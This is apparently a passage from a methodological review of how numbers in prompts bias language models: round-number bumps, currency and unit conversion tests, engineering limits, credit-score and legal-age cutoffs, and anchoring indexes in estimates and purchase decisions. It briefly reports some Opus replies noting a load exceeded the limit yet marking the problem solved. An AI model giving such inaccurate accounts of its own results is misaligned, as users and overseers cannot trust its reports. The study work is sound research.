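The last column is the most reliable, because the shorter ranges contain only one or two multiples of 10. Base models pick multiples of 10 about as often as other numbers, while tuned models almost never pick them. The comparison is imperfect because the base models' prompts included two worked examples, while the tuned models received a direct request. All the models were open and had at most 8 billion parameters, and Ansari relied mainly on one English prompt.

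Ansari suggests that tuning data may contain human habits of picking numbers, but could not test this because developers have not published the data. An earlier study, *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025), found that in about 10% of cases a small version of DeepSeek-R1 considered a central value while reasoning and immediately rejected it. For the range from 1 to 100, that value was usually 50 or 67. The rejection of 67, which is not round, suggests that roundness was not the only reason.

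A tuned model may thus favour round numbers in a portfolio and avoid them in a random pick. The numbers it names in one task poorly predict how it will react to a round price in another. Models can also prefer particular digits. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found that open models wrote small digits too often in calculations, and that disabling a few neurons partly corrected this. A surplus of answers such as 10 and 100 may therefore come partly from a preference for the digit 1.

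When a model reasons before answering, the numbers it writes down can affect its choice. Suppose it values the two hours saved at $97, rounds this to "about $100" in its reasoning and then compares the fee with that figure. The choice flips at $100 and stays flipped, so the curve has a step even though the model has learned no rule about $100. Reading the reasoning will often reveal this, and so will finding that the flip moves to a less round amount when the model is asked to answer immediately.

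### Restating the amount in another unit

The unit test changes the numeral but keeps the quantity the same, for instance by converting an amount to another currency. If the model's choice still flips at the same numeral, that suggests an effect of roundness or some other feature of how the number looks, whereas a flip at the equivalent quantity instead suggests a cutoff or a real valuation.

Take an exchange rate at which $1 is worth €0.93, so that $100 becomes €93 and €100 is worth about $107.53. Three versions of the invented model all refuse $100 after accepting $99, but they behave differently in euros:

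| What causes the refusal at $100 | Choices in dollars | Choices in euros |
|---|---|---|
| A rule about sums worth $100 or more | Refuses from $100 | Refuses from €93 |
| A reaction to three-digit numerals | Refuses from $100 | Refuses from €100 |
| A bump of −0.8 at multiples of 10, with a smooth switch point of $103 | Refuses $100, accepts $101 and $102, refuses from $104 | Accepts €93, refuses from €96 |

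In the last case, the test also reveals the model's actual switch point, because €96 is worth just over $103. The flip doesn't move to €100 because the fee is already too high by then. A round-number effect therefore doesn't have to produce a flip at a round number in the new currency.

The test cannot distinguish a cutoff from a valuation, since both depend on the quantity. To separate them, the experimenter can lengthen the wait, which should raise a valuation but not the limit in an office rule. The experimenter can also move the decision to a private household, where the office rule does not apply.

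Changing the currency can also change what the model assumes about the user. He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, asked five models what payment would justify a one-hour delay, and varied only the user's country. GLM-5.2 required an average of $1.10 for users in African countries and $6.30 for users in European ones. The study didn't test a change of currency, since all payments were in US dollars, but a prompt that switches to Swiss francs may lead a model to assume the user is Swiss. The experimenter should state the country in every version of the prompt. Stating the exchange rate also helps, although it adds another number that could influence the answer.

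Units other than currencies avoid this problem. A wait of 120 minutes is two hours, a walk of 5 kilometres is about 3.1 miles, and an age of 18 years is 216 months. It is best to test conversions in both directions, so that the test also includes figures that are round in the new unit but uneven in the old.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, changed the currency in a study of hotel bookings. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro each chose between two rooms in 240 pairs. The rooms differed in price and six other features, such as the view and access to a club. Reusens and colleagues used the choices to estimate the weight each model gave each feature. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight of price gives how much extra the model would pay for that feature.

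The five room prices ran from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 in steps of 400. At the study's exchange rate of 0.13, they became US$208, US$260, US$312, US$364 and US$416, which are mostly less round. The estimates stayed broadly similar, with exceptions that included a higher value for club access in GPT-4o and one run in which Llama preferred lower floors. Reusens and colleagues conclude that the models are fairly robust to a change of currency.

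This result counts against a large influence of round prices on the overall trade-offs, but we can learn little from it about flips at particular amounts. All five prices in Hong Kong dollars were round, so the study had no nearby non-round prices to compare them with. The estimate was also averaged over five widely spaced prices, so an unusual effect at one of them would barely change it.

Other changes to the prompt mattered more:

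- **Order of the rooms.** When the two rooms swapped places, the estimated value of a harbour view fell from HK$511 to HK$193 for Llama and rose from HK$116 to HK$365 for GPT-4o. For Gemini it moved only from HK$264 to HK$241.
- **Paraphrasing.** Gemini's estimates hardly changed, GPT-4o's varied more and Llama's varied most, with some values even turning negative.
- **Length of the description.** Cutting the description of the club's services roughly halved the value of club access for all three models. A more enticing description of the view almost doubled its value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two.

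A converted price should be tested in an otherwise identical prompt, with the options shown in both orders. If the description of the offer also changes, that change may move the switch point.

### A step at a calculated limit

$100 is a round number and may also be a learned cutoff. Yang and Wang (2026) largely avoided this overlap in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*. They gave 12 models engineering problems about steel beams, which collapse above a certain load, and turbine disks, which burst above a certain speed. The limit differed in each problem and usually wasn't round. In one problem, the beam collapsed at a load factor of 1.701 and the prompt specified a load factor of 2.211.

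Two independent methods of calculation established each limit c. Yang and Wang then set the stated load or speed d at a chosen distance from it:

m = d / c − 1

A positive m makes the design impossible. The prompts did not warn the models that a problem might be impossible. The model had to calculate several quantities and mark its answer "solved" or "cannot solve". For an impossible design, Yang and Wang counted a rejection if the model chose "cannot solve" or withheld a required value. They also counted rejections of possible designs, because a model that rejects everything has not found the limit.

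The table gives the results of the main experiment, from October 2026. Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and Fable are models by Anthropic.

| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Possible designs rejected (of 38) | Calls without an answer (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
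| GPT-6-Sol | 19 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 | 10 | 18 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 18 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A further set of problems came much closer to the limit. Across both sets, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs and none of the 70 possible ones. GPT-6-Astra missed one impossible design. The smallest violation was 0.01%, so any tolerance these models have is too small for the experiment to measure.

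In a dense scan of beam problems, Fable 5.1 switched from accepting to rejecting designs slightly above the true limit. It accepted all six designs that exceeded the limit by 0.03% and rejected all six that exceeded it by 0.1%. Its errors in calculating the limit were smaller than this, which is consistent with a deliberate allowance for tiny violations. But Fable also missed larger violations in the main experiment, so this pattern does not describe its behaviour in general. If a model assumes that the figures in the prompt are rounded, the smallest excesses may also not count as violations.

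The physical principle comes from training, but the model has to calculate the limit for each problem, so these limits are not learned cutoffs in the strict sense. The experiment shows that some current models can switch at a precise quantity even when it isn't a round number, but not that they apply remembered limits, such as a legal age, with the same precision.

The absence of a step is also not evidence that a model doesn't know the limit. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted beams that were 10% or 30% over the limit. But when Yang and Wang asked for the limit alone, the largest median error was 0.014%. Some replies from the two Opus models noted that the load was too high and still reported the problem as solved.

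An ambiguity in the original beam problems explains part of this. They did not specify which of two beam sections governed the strength at the middle support, and choosing the stronger one made 14 of the 20 impossible beams possible. The other six were impossible either way, but Opus 5 rejected only one of them and Opus 4.8 rejected none.

The wording of the question had a larger effect. Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 new impossible designs when it had to give a full answer with a single status, but rejected all 40 when asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed. On the original beams, its rejections rose from 3 to 10 out of 20 with a clearer instruction on when to decline, and to 14 when each quantity had its own status. These gains from the answer format did not carry over consistently to new problems.

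In the appointment example, a model might similarly classify a $120 fee as needing approval but pay it anyway because the user asked to avoid the wait. The experimenter can ask the model separately whether the fee breaks a rule. If its answer changes at $100 but its decision to pay does not, the model can detect the cutoff but does not act on it.

A model's choice may not switch sharply even when the prompt states a threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gave several open models the probability that their answer was correct and a threshold for answering. When the stated threshold rose by 0.40, the threshold at which OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 actually switched rose by only 0.07 to 0.31, and in Tulu 3 it fell. The choice curves were also far flatter than a step. Models responded more strongly when the prompt contained only the probabilities and no question, so having an answer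 of their own may have interfered with following the rule.

By contrast, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) found that 21 models made step-like choices when deciding whether to act on a score for the evidence. Their choices depended on whether the score was positive or negative, but not reliably on its size. A step function and a logistic curve predicted the choices equally well, so the fit alone does not establish a true cutoff.

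### Legal ages, credit scores and other familiar cutoffs

The direct way to find learned cutoffs would be to vary a number in small steps across well-known thresholds and record the model's decision at each step. Few studies have done this, and most studies near familiar thresholds were designed to answer other questions.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared the advice that six models gave to teenagers and adults who wanted to stop smoking. A difference can be appropriate, since doctors do not generally recommend prescription medicines for stopping smoking to minors. But comparing two age groups cannot show whether the advice changes at the legal age of 18, changes at another age or shifts gradually. Testing each age from 15 to 22 could show this, and would include 20 for comparison, a round number with no special legal status in many countries. Repeating the test with ages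 given in months would show whether a change at 18 years still occurs at 216 months.

Credit scores are especially useful here because a real cutoff and a rounder number lie close together. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) examined applications to human lenders in the United States. Refusals were much less common above a score of 600 and generally kept falling as scores rose. The two largest government-sponsored buyers of mortgages required a score of 620. If a model has learned that requirement, its approvals should rise at 620 and stay higher. If it reacts only to round hundreds, they should change at 600 and return to the previous trend at 601. The study's other notable threshold, debt payments of 50% of income, is less useful because it is also a round number.

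*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) varied credit scores from 500 to 850 when it asked a model about loans, in order to compare applicants described as Black or white. At low scores, the model was more confident about approving Black applicants than white applicants. The gap was largest below 600, and confidence for the two groups converged as scores approached and passed 650. The study did not test for a step at 620. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) recorded a model's logits for approving or refusing a mortgage. Logits would be ideal for locating a step, but the study analysed credit scores in groups, so a step between 610 and 630 would not be visible if both scores were in the same group.

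Many researchers treat a p-value of 0.05 as the boundary between a real finding and none. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017) cites experiments in which researchers from several fields looked only at whether the p-value was below 0.05, even when that was irrelevant to the question. Psychologists call a sudden loss of confidence at 0.05 the cliff effect. But *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (2020) describes earlier work in which only a small fraction of participants followed an all-or-nothing rule, while others showed milder tendencies. A model trained on such people's writing might have a steep slope at 0.05 rather than a clean step.

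No published study appears to have tested language models on p-values in small steps on either side of 0.05. An experimenter could ask a model how convincing a result is at 0.046, 0.048, 0.050, 0.052 and 0.054. In a common type of test, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a test statistic of 1.96, so the experimenter could also present the same results as test statistics. A flip at 1.96 would suggest that the model learned the statistical cutoff, while a flip at 2.00 would suggest a round-number effect.

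The best data are on price points. He et al. offered payments from $1 to $25 in steps of 50 cents, which covers every whole dollar and several rounder amounts such as $5, $10 and $20. Their paper reports only the switch points of fitted logistic curves, which smooth over any bump. The individual answers could support the regression with R(x), but the models ran at temperature 0, so a bump would show up only where it reversed the choice.

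The shopping experiments in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* confirm that models react to price, because the strong price effects largely vanished when prices were equal. But the experiments compared cheaper products with more expensive ones and did not vary price endings. Testing prices from $19.90 to $20.10 in one-cent steps would show whether a model's choices change only at $20.00, change there and stay changed at higher prices, or do nothing unusual at that price.

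## Testing whether a number in the prompt moves the answer

An anchor, such as the price of the user's last appointment, could also explain a flip at $100. The simplest way to test for this is to ask the model for an estimate instead of a decision. An estimate shows how far the anchor moved the answer, even when the shift is too small to take the model past its switch point between accepting and refusing.

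### The prompts to compare

Suppose the invented model has to estimate how many days a new patient waits to see a skin specialist. The experimenter puts different sentences in front of this question and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The answers here are invented too:

| Sentence before the question | Purpose | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 28 days |
| "The slot machine stopped on a cherry." | Control sentence without a number | 28 days |
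| "The slot machine stopped on 15." | Low anchor, irrelevant | 27 days |
| "The slot machine stopped on 49." | High anchor, irrelevant | 29 days |
| "A receptionist mentioned a wait of 15 days." | Low anchor, offered as information | 24 days |
| "A receptionist mentioned a wait of 49 days." | High anchor, offered as information | 34 days |

The most important comparison is between two prompts with the same wording, one with 15 and the other with 49. Only the numeral differs, so only the numeral or chance can explain a difference in the answers. A single anchor is weaker evidence, because any extra sentence can shift an answer. The cherry sentence measures that shift, since it is about as long as the anchor sentences but contains no number. The receptionist's remarks need their own control, such as "A receptionist mentioned the wait last week."

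Not every study has these controls. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) uses an anchored prompt that tells the model to compare the quantity with a given value before estimating it. The control prompt leaves out both the value and the comparison, so a difference between the model's answers to the two prompts could come from either the value or the comparison.

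Attributing the same two numbers to a receptionist and to a slot machine separates the effect of a number's presence from the effect of the information it carries. Moving towards the receptionist's number may be sensible because her remark is evidence about waiting times, while the slot machine's result is not. Jhang (2026) used this design in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, attributing identical numbers to a random-number generator or to a reliable reference source. According to Jhang, AnchorBench, a benchmark that Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues published in August 2026, also separates plausible from irrelevant anchors, across several ways of bringing a number into the prompt.

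The anchors should be neither absurd nor too close together. The psychologists Jacowitz and Kahneman, who developed the standard method in 1995, used the 15th and 85th percentiles of estimates by people who had seen no anchor. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) adapted 20 of their questions for language models and kept those percentiles. The method fails when a model gives the same unanchored answer every time, because both percentiles are the same number. Jhang avoided this by using the true value multiplied by 1.5 and the true value divided by 1.5 as the anchors.

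Each estimate should come from a separate conversation, because an earlier estimate can act as an anchor for the next one. The anchor should also stay in the same place in every prompt. *Bias by Necessity* treated position as a separate variable, moving the anchor from the first to the eighth sentence of the context.

### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman's index compares the movement in the answers with the distance between the anchors:

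anchoring index = (answer after high anchor − answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

With the receptionist's numbers, the answers differ by 10 days and the anchors by 34, so the index is 10/34, or 0.29. With the slot machine's numbers, it is 2/34, or 0.06. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the answers differed by as much as the anchors did. A negative index means the answers moved away from the anchors. The difference between the two indexes, 8/34 or 0.24, measures how much more weight the model gives to a number presented as information than to one from a slot machine.

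The baseline lets us measure each anchor's effect separately. The receptionist's low anchor is 13 days below the baseline and lowers the answer by 4 days, an index of 0.31. The high anchor is 21 days above the baseline and raises the answer by 6 days, an index of 0.29. The high anchor moves the answer by more days only because it is further from the baseline.

For quantities that can span several orders of magnitude, the logarithmic form works better:

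log index = [ln(answer after high) − ln(answer after low)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

In the waiting-time example, the log index is also 0.29. But suppose a model's baseline answer is 1,000, an anchor of 100 lowers it to 500, and an anchor of 10,000 raises it to 2,000. The ordinary index is 1,500/9,900, or 0.15, and depends mostly on the upward movement. The log index, which gives halving and doubling the same weight, is 0.30.

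Answers vary from run to run, so the index has a margin of error. If the waiting-time answers have a standard deviation of 8 days, the margin is about 0.09 with 50 runs per anchor. That is small enough to distinguish an index of 0.29 from zero, but reliably detecting an index of 0.06 would take about 250 runs per anchor. An experiment on anchoring in general also needs many questions, because repeating one question doesn't measure anchoring on others.

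A single extreme answer can distort a mean. One reply of 3,000 days among 50 raises the average by about 60 days. Medians avoid this but can hide a real effect. If the model answers "28" in 60% of runs after either anchor, the median is 28 both times, even if the anchor changes the other 40% of answers. An effect can also be hidden when a model gives the same answer in every run. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* tested five models on a pricing task, with 20 runs per condition, and found an index of 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4.5. The other three models gave the same answer in every run under both conditions. The anchor may have changed their logits without changing the most probable answer.

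### SynAnchors: eleven models and a hundred questions

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, built a dataset called SynAnchors with two kinds of test. In 60 questions, the model must first classify the answer as higher or lower than an anchor and then estimate it. For example, it compares the number of fjords in Norway with 2,500 before giving an estimate. The other 40 questions open with an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about a pelican's weight in kilograms. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, generated most of the questions, and human annotators filtered them and looked up the true values.

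For each comparison question, Huang and colleagues normally collected 100 answers after a high anchor and 100 after a low one. They counted the question as anchored if the two groups differed significantly and the index was above 0.4. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6, so the cutoff excludes effects weaker than those people typically show.

For the questions with an irrelevant number, the paper compared answers with and without the opening sentence and calculated the relative error. This is the average of |answer with number − answer without| divided by the answer without. A question counted as anchored if the difference was significant and the relative error was above 0.2. The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages in the paper.

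| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Anchored, comparison questions | Anchored, irrelevant numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.50 | 1 of 2 | 22 of 36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 21 of 44 | 27 of 40 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.59 | 17 of 29 | 14 of 38 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 34 of 54 | 13 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 26 of 60 | 14 of 40 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.39 | 10 of 26 | 18 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 23 of 60 | 11 of 38 |
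| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 29 of 60 | 8 of 40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 22 of 60 | 5 of 39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 19 of 60 | 6 of 40 |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 0.32 | 20 of 60 | 2 of 40 |

Across both tests, the share of anchored questions ranged from 22% for Qwen3 235B to 61% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, the smallest model. The 61% figure barely reflects the comparison questions, because the model gave enough usable answers to only two of the 60.

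The results for comparison questions are more reliable because they contrast a high anchor with a low one. But even for these, Huang and colleagues averaged the absolute value of the index, so an answer that moved away from the anchors also counts as anchoring, and random variation can only raise the average.

A bigger problem is that the relative error compares two separately sampled answers, which differ even without an anchor. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 18% of their mean, two of them differ by about 20% on average, which is the cutoff. Huang and colleagues reduced the scatter by removing the highest and lowest 15% of answers, but this weakens the significance test because the remaining answers look less variable than the originals. With normally distributed answers, about one comparison in five would come out significant without any real effect, instead of one in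 twenty. Some of the questions counted as anchored for the smallest models may therefore reflect erratic answers. There was also no control sentence without a number, so mentioning the slot machine could itself have shifted some estimates.

Huang and colleagues studied where anchoring arises inside Llama 3.1 8B. On ten anchored questions, they replaced internal values from one run of the model with values from another, a method called activation patching. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in the layers before the middle of the network, and the model's own reply of "higher" or "lower" had hardly any influence. The researchers conclude that anchoring is a shallow effect that arises early. But the anchor may stop mattering at its own position in the text because the network has already copied it to later positions, where it could still influence the answer. *Localizing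 Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) has since looked for the circuits involved.

### Whether reasoning weakens the pull

The two models with the fewest anchored questions in SynAnchors, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-R1, both reason at length before answering. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning somewhat reduces anchoring. But the two models are also far larger than most of the others, and GPT-4o, which doesn't reason in this way, was anchored on 27 of 99 questions, compared with 22 and 25 of 100 for those two, a difference that chance could easily produce.

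They also found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where the model was not anchored, and suggest that other information had diluted the anchor's influence. The causation could also be reversed, with the model discussing the anchor when it has little other information to use. Prompting smaller models to reason in two stages reduced the share of anchored questions from 35% to 25% for Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stayed at about 40% for Qwen2.5 7B.

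A better test varies the amount of reasoning within one model. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, did this with 30 management scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases. Seven models answered on a fixed scale, and Kraishan divided the difference between the control and treatment answers by the length of the scale. Of the six biases, only anchoring moved the models in the same direction as people.

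More reasoning did not reliably reduce the biases in any model. Reasoning models were more biased than comparable models without reasoning by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this difference was not significant. An instruction to restate the numbers in the prompt lowered the anchoring effect in all five scenarios, but additional reasoning did not.

The amount of reasoning varied less than the token limits did. Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 reasoning tokens at every limit above zero, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 at the highest. DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 had no option to turn reasoning off and averaged more than 1,000 tokens at every setting. The experiment is good evidence that a few hundred tokens of reasoning do not remove anchoring, but with five anchoring scenarios it could have missed a modest reduction.

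### Confidence as a predictor

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, studied which questions are most vulnerable to anchoring. They took 50 questions and their anchors from Röseler, Weber and colleagues' *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (2022), which collects data from anchoring studies on people. They tested six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. From each of the Llama and Qwen families, they used a base model, a version tuned to follow instructions and a distilled version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

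Each question appeared without an anchor, after a low anchor and after a high one. For Gandhi's age at death, the anchor sentence said that a slot machine had stopped on 64 or 79. Owusu and Feldman did not sample answers. They calculated the probability of each of nine candidate answers, from 64 to 79 in this case, and measured how much the anchor changed these probabilities:

shift = ½ Σ |P(answer with anchor) − P(answer without anchor)|

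The shift is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if they move entirely to other answers. Confidence is the probability of the most likely candidate when there is no anchor.

More confident models shifted less, by about 0.04 for each standard deviation increase in confidence. Accuracy made no significant difference once the regression included confidence, so confident models resisted anchors about equally well whether they were right or wrong. The link with confidence was stronger after tuning. Among the base models, it appeared within Llama's and more weakly within Qwen's, but it was close to zero when the two were pooled, apparently because their confidence levels were not comparable.

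This could help an experimenter pick out vulnerable questions before testing any anchors, but part of the link is arithmetic. As with bumps at round amounts, the same change in log odds changes the probability less when the model is far from indifferent. A drop of 0.5 in log odds lowers the leading answer's probability from 62% to 50%, but from 95% only to 92%. Repeating the analysis with log odds would show whether confident models also resist the anchor on that scale.

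High anchors changed the probabilities more than low ones in nearly all models and at nearly all levels of confidence. Two features of the experiment make this hard to interpret:

- **Distance.** The regressions did not include how far each anchor lay from the model's own answer. In the waiting-time example, the high anchor also moves the answer by more days, although the two pulls are almost equal in proportion to distance.
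- **Direction.** The shift counts any change in the probabilities, including a change away from the anchor. In the base models, at least 92% of shifts went towards the anchor. In the instruction-tuned models, 78% to 86% did so for high anchors but only 50% to 64% for low ones, which is at best a little better than chance.

The low anchors affected the instruction-tuned models' answers but did not consistently lower them. In the Gandhi example, both anchors were also candidate answers, so a model could raise the probability of 79 after reading 79 just because it tends to repeat numbers it has just read. If its estimate of the age had moved up, 77 and 78 should also become more probable relative to 70.

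### Known facts and invented quantities

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) suspected that models might imitate famous psychology experiments from their training data, and tested this on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, by varying two things in the prompt. The prompt either named the experiment as a study of anchoring or presented it as a routine estimation task. The question was about either general knowledge or an invented commodity that the model could not have learned about.

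On general-knowledge questions, the median anchoring index was 0 in all six conditions, which combined the two descriptions of the task with three versions of the model's assigned personality. On invented quantities, the median was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model roughly returned the anchor. Naming the experiment raised the index only slightly, from 0.95 to 1.01 when the model had no assigned personality, so the model did not need to recognise the experiment to show the effect.

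A median of 0 means at least half of the measured indices were zero or below, so the anchor may still have affected some of the general-knowledge questions. Bose used medians because 3% to 4% of the answers about invented quantities were many orders of magnitude above an implausibly small anchor. The anchoring results come from one model, tested only at temperature 0.7.

Jhang's results for newer models fit the same pattern. The models answered 50 factual questions, with a high anchor 2.25 times the low one. When the anchors came from a random-number generator, gpt-oss-120B had an average log index of 0.04, so its answers were about 3% higher after the high anchor than after the low one. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model running without reasoning, had an index of 0.95, so its answers were more than twice as high after the high anchor.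 Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one lowered the index to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but raised it to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120B.

The small indices do not show that newer models resist anchors in general. In preliminary tests, GPT-6.1-Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered so many of the questions correctly from memory that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests of anchoring for them. A model that can recall the correct answer can give it regardless of the anchor. gpt-oss-120B looked almost immune to anchors on Jhang's questions, but in Bose's experiment it followed the anchor almost completely when it had no fact to recall. A model cannot recall the value of two hours of a user's time either, so tests on factual questions may understate how much a planted price affects its answer.

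### Bias or sensible use of information

Bose objects to the results on invented quantities because returning the anchor may be the right answer when the prompt contains nothing else to go on. Someone who has never heard of a commodity and reads a single figure about it could reasonably take that figure as the best estimate.

Statistics gives a standard rule for how far an estimate should move. Let s be the uncertainty of one's own estimate and r the typical error of the source, both as standard deviations. If both errors are normally distributed, the best combined estimate is:

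estimate = w × anchor + (1 − w) × own estimate, where w = s² / (s² + r²)

Since the answer moves by w for every unit the anchor moves, w is also the anchoring index of an ideal reasoner. It is 0 for someone who already knows the answer and close to 1 for someone who knows nothing. gpt-oss-120B's results come close to both values. If the invented model's own estimate of the waiting time is uncertain by 8 days and receptionists are typically off by 12, w is 64/208, or 0.31. The index of 0.29 for the receptionist's numbers could therefore be entirely reasonable.

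The same rule gives a random number a weight w of 0, however little the model knows, because the number's error as a source is in effect unlimited. Qwen3-8B's index of 0.95 therefore cannot be a sensible use of information, since the prompt attributed the numbers to an unrelated random-number generator. The same is true of people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, where the numbers came from a wheel of fortune. In many other tests, using the number could be sensible. A question such as "Is the wait longer or shorter than 49 days?" can suggest that 49 is a plausible figure, because people seldom ask about values that are far off.

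Bose's experiment jumps from full knowledge to none, whereas people typically rely partly on an anchor when they know something about the answer. Deciding between bias and sensible use requires questions with graded knowledge, which Bose has not yet run. One way to build them is to invent a clinic and state how long a varying number of earlier patients waited. The prompt then adds one more number, either as the wait of a further patient or as the result of a slot machine, and asks for the average wait at the clinic. If all the patients' waits are equally informative and the model has no other expectations about the clinic, the number from a further patient deserves the same weight as each of the others:

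| Earlier waits in the prompt | Ideal index, further patient | Ideal index, slot machine | Index if the model averages every number it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

A falling index for the further patient could mean that the model uses information sensibly or that it averages every number in the prompt. The slot machine distinguishes between these explanations, because a model that uses information sensibly should ignore the slot machine's number in every row. This includes the first row, where the model might rely on what it knows about clinics in general or decline to answer. If the slot machine's index stays above zero and grows as the number of earlier waits shrinks, that would indicate a bias that gets stronger with uncertainty. The earlier waits can also act as anchors, so the experimenter should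 shuffle their order between runs and keep their average the same in every row that has any.

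## When a planted number changes a decision

An anchor can change a model's estimate without changing its decision. Suppose the invented model is buying a desk lamp for its user. It values the lamp at $24 after reading a low number and at $34 after reading a high one, and buys whenever the price is below its valuation. It buys at $20 and refuses at $40 whichever number it read. The number changes the decision only at prices between $24 and $34.

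### From a shifted estimate to a flipped choice

If the valuation is L after the low anchor and H after the high one, switching anchors flips the choice at price p exactly when p lies between L and H. The width of this band is the anchoring index times the distance between the anchors. With anchors of 15 and 49 and an index of 0.29, the band is about $10 wide.

Sampling blurs the edges of the band. If the model's logit margin falls by 0.5 for each extra dollar, it buys this often at temperature 1:

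| Price | After the low number | After the high number |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 99% | 100% |
| $22 | 73% | 100% |
| $29 | 8% | 92% |
| $36 | 0% | 27% |
| $45 | 0% | 0% |

Every $5 the anchor adds to the valuation adds 2.5 to the margin, whatever the price. As with bumps at round amounts, a given shift has the most effect when the model is close to indifferent, because a small shift d changes the probability P of buying by about d × P × (1 − P), which is largest when P is near 0.5.

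The share of decisions that an anchor flips therefore depends on which cases the experimenter picked, so on its own it is a poor measure of the anchor's strength. The lamp anchors flip 20% of decisions when prices are spread evenly from $10 to $60, all of them when prices run from $24 to $34, and none when prices are above $40.

Experiments on shopping show this for persuasive sentences, which shift a choice in the same way. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose a product described as "chosen by over 10,000 customers" in all 144 trials, and one with a neutral sentence almost as reliably. But it still chose the first product more than half the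 time up to a premium of 12.9%, and the second only up to about 2%, a difference that a test at equal prices would have missed.

The premium depends on how far the sentence shifts the margin and how steeply the margin falls with price. Dividing the shift by the slope gives the width of the price band in which the sentence changes the choice. Amazon's Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time at a 10% premium, so its margin falls slowly with price and even a modest shift produces a wide band. For three of the sentences, it still preferred the product at more than double the price.

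The experimenter can test for an anchor in the appointment example by measuring the choice curve twice, once with a last appointment that cost $60 and once with one that cost $140. If the switch point is $91.60 in the first case and $107.60 in the second, the index is 16/80, or 0.2. An experimenter who tried only an $80 fee would see the model accept in both cases and might conclude that the earlier price has no effect.

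The rule also helps interpret a flip that falls exactly on the planted number. With an index of 0.3, an anchor of $100 moves a switch point of $80 only to $86. A flip at exactly $100 would need an index close to 1 or a switch point already near $100. Otherwise, the model is more likely comparing the fee with the last one and rejecting any fee as high. Changing the last price to $110 distinguishes the two explanations, because a direct comparison would move the flip to $110, while a partial pull would move it to $89.

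### An earlier score in the prompt

Companies use language models to grade the work of other models and send weak work back for revision. The earlier grade often stays in the prompt when a model grades the next version. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested what it does to the new grade. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as acceptance. The prompts came in three conditions:

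- The first gave no information about earlier evaluations.
- The second called the text a revision.
- The third called it a revision and added an attempt number and an earlier score, drawn at random from 0 to 3.99.

The texts were the same in all three conditions, so an independent grader would give the same average in each. The table compares the third condition with the first. The three conditions together produced 185,271 usable scores. The intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of texts.

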